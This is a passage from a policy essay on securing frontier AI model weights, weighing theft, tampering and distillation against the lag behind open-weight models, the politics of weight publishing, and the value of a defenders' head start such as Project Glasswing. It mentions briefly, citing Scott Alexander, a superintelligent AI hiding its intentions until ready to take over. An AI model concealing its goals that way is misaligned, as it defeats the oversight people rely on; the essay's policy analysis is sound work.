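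The data for the later stages of training mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker needs inside access to alter it. Replacing the finished model with a poisoned copy also requires inside access. Delaney and Acharya point out that saboteurs would get in the same way as thieves, so barriers against one also help against the other. But some protections against theft, such as limits on how much data can leave a network, do not stop an intruder from changing a file inside it. To guard against tampering, Banerjee recommends signed records of how a developer trained a model, and regular checks that the model in use still matches the original.

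### Who can run the weights

Whether stolen or downloaded, the weights of the largest models are of little use to someone with an ordinary computer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes. The chip company AMD (2026) ran the model on one machine with eight data-centre graphics processors. Eight processors with 288 gigabytes of memory each have about 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves some room for working memory.

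Running the model for many users takes far more graphics processors. Thunder Compute, which rents them out, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 for a commercial service. Thunder Compute also states that no single machine can hold Kimi K3, but AMD's test shows that one can. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a plan by a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes a cheaper method that would keep much of the model in the ordinary memory of second-hand servers, but it gives no results.

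The need for computing power limits both thieves and downloaders, but downloaders have an easier time. AMD published its working set-up on 27 July 2026, the date by which Moonshot had planned to publish the weights. People without their own machines can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. A thief has to steal or rebuild the software that runs the model, and can't openly ask a hosting company for help. For someone with few resources, a free model is therefore worth more than an equally good stolen one.

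Using a stolen model to speed up AI research takes much more computing power than using it for a single attack on a company's network, because the thief has to run many copies of the model and test the ideas they produce. States that can build on a large scale are best placed to benefit. Delaney and Acharya think China's energy supply and willingness to build could give it the advantage if it stole a model that could automate research.

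### Which thieves the limit applies to

The second premise fits criminals who want a capable model without safeguards. They need a model that can do the job, even if it isn't the best in the world, and open-weight models can already do some of these jobs. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox. A criminal who stole an unreleased model would have a longer lead than the published lag suggests, but the lead would still end when an open-weight model caught up. Few criminals are likely to try. Banerjee thinks attackers with modest skills are very unlikely to succeed in stealing from a leading laboratory, and he worries much more about states.

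A state that wants a model only for spying or hacking is in much the same position as a criminal, except that it is better at stealing and may value a few months' lead more. But a state that is trying to build the best models itself can gain advantages that last after an equally good model becomes free to download. It can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, apply the developer's methods to the models it trains next, or tamper with a model that its rivals depend on.

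## Does security itself help to cause the lag?

The third premise of the argument about public models treats the measured lag as the most that security can protect, which makes sense only if security doesn't affect the lag. But analysts have measured the lag only while the leading developers guarded their weights to some degree (around SL2 or SL3, by Thiergart's informal estimate in 2025) and while some of their unpublished methods reached rivals anyway. Better or worse security might have produced a different lag.

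### Four cases

Suppose the lag is four months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026. Suppose also a developer uses a new model internally for three and a half months before releasing it, about the delay between Anthropic's first use of Claude Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5. Only the first row of this table is an observation. The other rows are rough calculations, because nobody has measured the lag after a successful theft or under near-perfect security.

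| Case | Lag after the public release |
|---|---|
| Present security | 4 months |
| A state steals the weights and keeps them private | 4 months, or as little as half a month if the state's open-weight developers can learn from the stolen model |
| Someone steals the weights and publishes them | None, if they appear by the release date |
| Tighter security that also stops secrets leaking | More than 4 months; about 6 to 9 if leaks now double the efficiency of open-weight developers |

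A state that steals a model's weights and keeps them to itself gains the capability immediately, but published estimates of the lag don't change because the public has no new model to download. Those estimates could fall if the state shares the model with its own companies. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese companies with access to unreleased American models could use distillation to transfer their abilities to smaller, cheaper models. At present, followers can learn from a model only once it is on sale. If a theft let them start three and a half months earlier and they worked at the same speed, the lag would fall from four months to half a month.

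Publishing a closed model's stolen weights removes the lag for that model only. The next closed model would again be ahead, though probably for less time, because everyone could study the published one and build on it.

The estimate for tighter security depends on how fast methods improve. Ho and colleagues found that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. If leaked secrets make open-weight developers twice as efficient, stopping the leaks would set them back 4.6 months and increase the lag to almost nine months.

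The LessWrong forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model falls faster, by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles every two to three months, which gives the lower end of the range. One commenter objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used far more computing power than they needed. The assumption that leaks double efficiency is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure.

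If leaks shorten the measured lag by x months, then

exclusive use under full security = measured lag + x

The measured lag is a true ceiling on the value of security only if nothing open-weight developers rely on reaches them through poor security. If the measured lag is four months and leaks have shortened it by three, full security would protect seven months of exclusive use. More leakage shortens the measured lag, which makes security appear less valuable.

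A defender of the third premise could answer that the premise is about weights, while x comes mostly from leaked secrets, and tighter security for weights doesn't stop researchers from talking. This reply is fair if a developer secures only its weights and no thief passes stolen weights on to open-weight developers. It is weaker if the same security also protects methods, as in RAND's scale for algorithmic secrets.

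### What lets open-weight developers keep up

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can stay close. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho doubts that inventing better methods explains much. DeepSeek has invented efficient methods of its own, but many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer design, came from Google and OpenAI.

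Some of these advances reach everyone through published research, which laboratory security does not affect. Chinese developers also learn a great deal from one another. Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) describes many Chinese laboratories that build on their peers' innovations and have closer ties to universities than American companies do. The best open-weight model at any time may therefore draw on the work of several companies.

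Followers also learn from a release that something can be done, as with OpenAI's o1. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. According to figures from the post reported by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1 scored 142.5. The improvement must have come almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining. At the frontier's pace before reasoning models, a gain of that size would have taken more than two years.

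DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview. Ho also heard, second-hand, that Anthropic had reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small team of academics who knew only the outline of its design built their own version, which scored 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Better protection of the weights would not have stopped these followers, because the leaders themselves had shown what was possible.

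Some unpublished knowledge spreads through staff. Lambert says it is accepted in Silicon Valley that people discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends. Others take what they know to a new employer. Ho points out that researchers move in both directions, and that the richest companies probably attract the best ones. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for differences in prices. So these moves don't clearly favour the followers. Tighter control over who knows which methods would still probably slow the leaks.

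Ho finds distillation the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up. He guesses that it lets them come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Lambert also thinks distillation explains much of how they catch up, but that it explains less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

Distillation mostly depends on access to a closed model's public service, so protecting the weights doesn't prevent it. But followers can't distil from a model that its developer keeps to itself unless someone steals it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an unreleased model in November 2026 that scored 186.3 on its internal index, about seven points above Fable 5.2, its best public model.

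Intrusions and disloyal staff could also help followers. In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) listed both among the ways Chinese companies could acquire American models, algorithmic secrets and training data. But she warned against assuming that Chinese progress comes only from theft, and called the country's AI researchers innovative.

### What holds them back

Computing power is the main disadvantage. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Ho.

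The imbalance between countries is similar. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. 何映辰 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are slower models, partly because of American export controls.

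Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* had earlier estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may be significant, since by one estimate smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Chinese developers can also rent computing power through the cloud, so neither share shows exactly how much they can use.

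Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* mentions a lack of money as another cause besides export controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Copying a method doesn't remove the disadvantage, because most of a lab's computing power goes to experiments rather than training the final model. Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they can't simply be copying finished recipes. Training a model with a rival's method might take three months, so a four-month lag would leave only one month after release to work out the method. Followers presumably know a good deal about the method before release, or adapt models they have already trained.

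Some methods also help small developers less than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A follower with smaller training runs would gain less from copying such a method than the leader did from using it.

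### Chips or methods

Kaplan's post seems to contradict Ho's view that computing power is the biggest factor. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding that number.

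A run of that size is large, but a well-funded follower could probably manage it. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in three months.

The figure calls for some caution. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not said which new algorithms it used or how much each one helped.

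Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. He and Ho therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Kaplan describes what improved one company's models from year to year, and that company could afford a great many experiments. Ho compares companies that can afford very different numbers of experiments.

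Stopping leaks could lengthen the lag a lot if followers are behind mainly because they don't know the leaders' methods, which a thief can copy. It would lengthen the lag only a little if they are behind mainly because they have fewer chips, since a thief can't copy a data centre.

Anthropic behaves as if its methods would help its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". AI labs usually keep even how much computing power they use for training secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that publishing the company's figures would weaken its competitive position. He also said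 the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data.

### How much each cause explains

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations, and Ho gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for o1. On these rough figures, DeepSeek caught up, at least on some benchmarks, with about a tenth of the computing power. If general progress in methods improves efficiency sixfold a year, 130 days of it would cut the computing power needed by a factor of only 1.9. That leaves a factor of about five for everything else, including distillation, DeepSeek's own inventions, leaked secrets and any waste in OpenAI's training.

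Higher estimates of the catch-up rate leave less to explain. At 60 times a year, the same 130 days give a factor of 4.3, which leaves a factor of 2.3 unexplained. This doesn't show that leaks and distillation matter less, because the rate is estimated from the performance of real followers and so already includes whatever help they got from the leaders.

Another calculation suggests that followers get a lot of help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

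pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With the same amount of labour and a tenth of the computing power, a developer would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace. Relying only on its own ideas, it would fall almost eight months further behind every year. The measured lag has not grown nearly that fast, so much of the followers' progress probably comes from other people's work. The formula ignores, though, that an idea is easier to find when someone else has shown that it works. It also describes a single follower, while the best open-weight model at any time comes from whichever of several developers is doing best.

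The calculation can't separate legitimate sources of help from illegitimate ones. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes most of the help to distillation. The advocacy group argues that the best Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind American ones because each cycle of distillation and release takes a few months. It thinks the American lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer benefits from distillation, others can distil from its model, and that using American models to generate training data saves Chinese developers computing power.

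A steady lag is weak evidence for this explanation, because other causes would produce one too. Ho attributes the steady lag to a gap in computing power that has not changed much. The lag would also be fairly regular if followers need about three months to train a model and a few more weeks to copy a method. Toner considers several other factors at least as important as distillation. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that analysts don't think this is the only explanation.

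Several organisations think policy can change the lag. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the size of the American lead depends on restricting Chinese developers' computing power and on disrupting distillation. The think tank IFP recommends similar measures to extend the lead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures, since they would hold back its competitors. But if such measures can lengthen the lag, its present length depends partly on how well American companies protect their work.

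Open-weight models probably lag because their developers have limited computing power, and the lag is probably months rather than years because those developers can draw on published research, distillation and the example set by the leaders. There is no good evidence that they depend on stolen weights, so better protection of weights alone would probably not lengthen the public lag much. The effect of leaked secrets is much harder to estimate. It could be anything from a few weeks to several months, and none of these figures would include the effect of undetected intrusions.

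A clearer answer would need one cause to change while the others stayed the same, but in 2026 they changed together. The United States took a larger share of new computing power, Anthropic restricted access to some of its strongest models, and growing use of reinforcement learning made distillation less useful.

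## Will near-frontier weights go on being published?

A stolen capability will later become free to download only if a company with a model near the frontier chooses to publish its weights. Few companies could do this, and most of them are Chinese.

### The companies that publish

| Company | Latest large model | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, since 4 November 2026 |
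| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.3 | Yes, since 28 August |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro | Yes |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | No, although Qwen3.8-Max's have been since August |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | Yes, since 1 December |
| Reflection AI (US) | Beam | Yes, since early October |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | Planned, as of August |

Google and OpenAI have published models too, such as Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, but they keep their best ones closed.

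Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and sells access to it without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). This may be a return to its earlier practice, since Qwen3.8-Max was the first model in the Max series whose weights Alibaba published, according to a post on a Korean developers' site, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). The company still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. The public also lost little at the time from the decision to withhold Qwen4-Max, because the model came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 was among the models that beat it on others.

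If one company stops publishing its weights, the lag changes little as long as others near the frontier keep publishing theirs. Even without any Chinese models, Amazon's Ergo would have kept the lag in early December to about six months. But a new Chinese regulation or a shortage of money could affect several Chinese developers at once.

### Why they give weights away

A start-up that publishes a strong model gets attention, which helps it find investors and staff. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers have too few chips to serve many users while also training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can do some of the serving. Alibaba can also hope people who build on Qwen will buy its cloud services.

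American companies have different reasons. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run a downloaded model and has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*).

In a joint report of November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argue that China plans to make other countries dependent on its technology. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They expect Chinese developers to attract users with low prices and charge them more once leaving has become difficult. The committees treat China as an adversary throughout,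 so their account of its motives calls for some caution, but they can point to some new licences that require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

GLM-5.3's licence allows commercial use, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before it can offer the model to others as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Terms like these may let a developer earn some money from large hosting companies without closing its models. They would do little to stop criminals, who can ignore the licence.

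### Training costs and weak revenue

A developer that publishes its weights pays for the training, then competes for customers with hosting companies that paid for none of it. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that economics determines the supply of open models, regardless of demand. He expected Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly by the end of 2026, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later.

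By early December there were signs that Chinese developers were under strain, but no clear confirmation. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and covering them with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. In late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the American government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods Chinese developers had long relied on. The Commerce Department had introduced a new rule that month. Anthropic had already acted against distillation, and Zhou reports the company's claim that new defences cut the amount of reasoning text others could extract from Claude by 90 to 99%.

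These measures make it harder to get chips and training data, which is a different problem from a lack of investors. Moonshot and Z.ai both published stronger models in the second half of the year. But if funding did begin to shrink in November, Lambert's delay means the effects would become visible between February and August 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. State support could also postpone those effects, since a government that wants influence abroad may cover losses that private investors would not.

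A developer that runs short of money might lengthen the public lag in one of two ways. It might keep publishing but fall further behind the frontier, or it might stay close to the frontier and start charging for its best model, as Alibaba does for Qwen4-Max.

### What Beijing might do

The Chinese government could stop these releases if it wanted to. In June and early July 2026, its Ministry of Commerce led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks covered both open and closed models. Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to steal or leak private AI technology. Any limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters' sources, on whom the story relies, did not know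 when or whether they would take effect.

A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, and more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or within China.

In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. He thinks it is unlikely to restrict releases out of fear that dissidents will use open models, since it already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason.

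Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August was an early test of how a developer would handle a model with much stronger hacking skills. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its page for the model, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" late in training. The company was concerned enough to delay the release for an extra two weeks of safety evaluation, but it then published the weights, and the government did not stop it. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, four months after news of the talks in Beijing.

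### The American dispute of summer 2026

Some American officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The department also circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. Officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation blocked these efforts, but the launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived them.

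Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), adds Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August.

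The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can break into them or misuse them. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid premature restrictions. But the letter does not commit any company to publishing anything. OpenAI and Google signed it while keeping their best models closed, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence that companies will keep publishing near-frontier weights.

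Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, which it could do without publishing anything. He also fears cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thinks banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to prevent them, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

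Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he worries that an attacker could quickly make a dangerous virus, while a defence would take years. His testing proposal could still keep some models from the public, because the most capable open-weight models might fail if regulators required them to be safe even with their safeguards removed.

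The White House considered much harsher measures. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Amodei's statement does not necessarily contradict this account, because he rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category and could still support narrower restrictions.

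In August the White House also left Chinese open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Standard. Tech Brew suggests that officials may have seen little point in testing safeguards that anyone can remove, and may have wanted to encourage American companies to publish more weights. As of mid-October, Zhou found no broad ban on commercial use of Chinese models. Members of Congress had proposed narrower bans on using them in federal agencies and the Defense Department, and some of these bills would also cover software or models derived from them.

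Few of these measures would directly affect what a thief can download. A company in China can publish weights for people elsewhere to copy, whether or not American agencies may use them. Z.ai, for example, is already on the Entity List. The ban on cloud business might have had more effect over time by reducing Chinese developers' income. Lambert doubts that any country can ban open models effectively, because another government could afford to train and release a model somewhat behind the frontier.

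### The case for waiting

Scott Alexander thinks open-weight AI probably can't last, but he would not spend effort on banning it now. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that governments resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then react very strongly after one. He therefore thinks early action is worth fighting for only when acting after the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

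He does not put hacking there, because he expects that if criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, governments will ban the models long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. AI will make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and an attack that killed two people would be enough to cause a panic. He acknowledges that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack as a warning. But he expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks hacking alone would get people's attention.

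Alexander also thinks a campaign for an early ban would fail and use up political goodwill that AI safety advocates need for other causes. Open models have real benefits, since they are the only ones users can fully own. If supporters of open models are right that defenders can keep up, an early ban would sacrifice those benefits unnecessarily.

His plan works only if a government can act in time after the first disaster. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, and no ban could recall the models that had already caused the damage. His forecast also undermines the second premise of the argument about public models. If governments ban open weights once they become dangerous enough, a closed model stolen just before the ban may never have a free equivalent.

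### If releases stop

If developers stop publishing weights above some level of capability, guarding a closed model that is no better than those already public will still have little value. For more capable models, nobody knows when a free equivalent will arrive, if ever, so the lag has no upper limit and the third premise no longer limits the value that security protects.

Even a small chance of this can matter. If q is the probability that publishing stops before open-weight models reach a stolen model's level, then

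expected exclusive use = (1 − q) × L + q × T

where L is the lag if publishing continues and T is how long the stolen model would stay useful if it doesn't. Suppose L is six months and T is three years. With no chance of a stop, the expected period of exclusive use is six months. A 5% chance raises it to seven and a half months, and a 20% chance raises it to a year. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show that a lab can't rely on the measured lag alone.

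The capability gap would also grow if open-weight models stopped improving. At the frontier's recent pace, the gap of 8 index points that Epoch AI found in early 2026 would reach 22 points after a year. By Epoch AI's conversion, the best closed model could then complete tasks about 21 times as long as the best open one could, up from three times as long at the start.

If near-frontier weights stop being published, the change will most likely affect dangerous models. The Chinese legal experts' tiers and Amodei's safety tests would both allow the release of ordinary models and could hold back those with the greatest potential for harm. The measured lag in general ability might then stay at a few months, while the lag in advanced hacking or biology could keep growing. Weight security would gain the most value for the models whose theft could do the most damage. Developers that had stopped publishing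 would also have to guard their weights, because people who could no longer download their best models might try to steal them.

Stopping new releases would not remove the old ones. Khawam (2026) makes a similar point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*: export controls come too late once weights are public. GLM-5.3's page lists about 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions. Some of those downloads are probably repeats, but nobody could find and delete every copy.

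A well-equipped company can also keep improving a published model, although Alexander is somewhat reassured that most owners can use an open model but can't develop it further as a frontier lab would. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled the scores on tests of building attacks. If governments had banned new releases in July 2026, GLM-5.2 would still have been public, and another company with enough skill and computing power might have made similar improvements.

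## What is a head start of a few months worth?

Even if developers keep publishing weights near the frontier, someone who steals a closed model gets its capabilities some months before a free equivalent appears. According to the argument about public models, preventing that head start brings only a small benefit. That is true only if a thief can do little with the capabilities in those months.

### An expression for the value protected

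Extra security lowers the chance that someone steals a model. What that is worth depends on what the thief would have done before everyone else had a similar model:

value protected = (p₀ − p₁) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_H)

Here p₀ is the chance of theft without the extra security and p₁ is the chance with it. H is the number of months from the theft until a public equivalent exists. The terms v₁, v₂ and so on are the harm the thief does, or the advantage the thief gains, in each of those months. Each v counts only what the thief could not have done with the best free model of the time. Gains that outlast the head start, such as a faster research programme, have to be added separately.

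The inputs below are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft without the extra security | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of theft with it | 3% | 10% |
| Harm per month | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Months until a public equivalent | 2 | 8 |
| Value protected | $0.8 million | $2.4 billion |

The high result is 3,000 times the low one. The length of the head start accounts for a factor of 4, the change in the chance of theft for a factor of 15, and the monthly harm for a factor of 50. Cutting the head start in the high case from eight months to four would still leave a result of $1.2 billion. A precise figure for the lag would therefore narrow the range much less than a precise figure for the monthly harm.

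The months of a head start may not all be worth the same. If a thief needs three months to find computing power and get the model running, a four-month head start gives them one useful month and an eight-month head start gives them five, so doubling the head start multiplies its value by five. But if the thief would do most of the damage in the first few weeks, before anyone has repaired the flaws the model can find, the later months matter much less, and even a short head start has most of the value of a long one.

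### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The closest thing to a natural experiment on a head start of a few months began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a clear improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, so through Project Glasswing it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software and asked them to find the flaws in their software before then.

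The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic offered them $100 million worth of free use and gave another $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after six weeks, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

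Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, present the months in between as a head start for trusted defenders, and add that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

The case shows that defenders can get a lot done in under five months if they have the better model and attackers do not, but not how much harm they prevented. Anthropic is describing its own programme, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had released the model to everyone in April, when many more defenders could also have used it.

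By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to remarks by Nathan Lambert reported in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026). Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. It also bears on the expression above, because if a capability does little visible damage in its first month when anyone can use it, one thief with the same capability might not have done much either.

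But that inference is weak. By September, defenders had been repairing software for months, whereas a thief in April would have found all the flaws still unrepaired. Attacks can take months to discover, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. A state that stole the model for spying would also try to leave no evidence that could be traced to it.

### Restricted access and weight security

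Three protections kept Mythos Preview's abilities from attackers: weight security, restricted access and filters on hacking requests. Weight security was needed throughout. Restricted access kept out ordinary customers for the first 63 days. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and filters replaced restricted access. Anyone could pay to use Fable 5 for the remaining 80 days, except for almost three weeks when Anthropic suspended it.

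A thief with the weights would have escaped both other protections, so the head start depended on nobody stealing the model. But we can't tell from this case how much security that took. There is no public report of a theft, which might be because Anthropic's defences were good, no capable attacker made a serious attempt, or a theft went unnoticed.

The harm from a theft also depends on whether the stolen weights are published. If a state steals a model only for its own use, defenders lose their head start against that state but still have time to prepare for other attackers. If someone publishes the weights, defenders lose their head start against all attackers.

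Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, gives a reason to think a stolen Mythos would have helped criminals less than it seems. In his view, most of the criminal economy would gain from a private AI agent that can help with many tasks, because no single hard task is holding it back. Such an agent could, for example, let one person direct teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. GLM-5.2 already offered that in June, with no provider watching. For this kind of criminal, a weaker model that nobody monitors may be more useful than a stronger one available only through a provider's service. Stolen frontier weights would be both strong and private, but they would add less for a criminal who already has a free private model than for one who has none.

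### Time to prepare

Anthropic's plan for Glasswing follows an existing idea. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. Helping someone attack a power grid or make a known virus takes a fixed level of ability, so anyone trying to keep that ability from ever spreading has to control more and more people and equipment. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and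 less uranium, until the authorities have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

Toner would use the buffer to strengthen defences. Against hacking, the suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch rather than expert advice.

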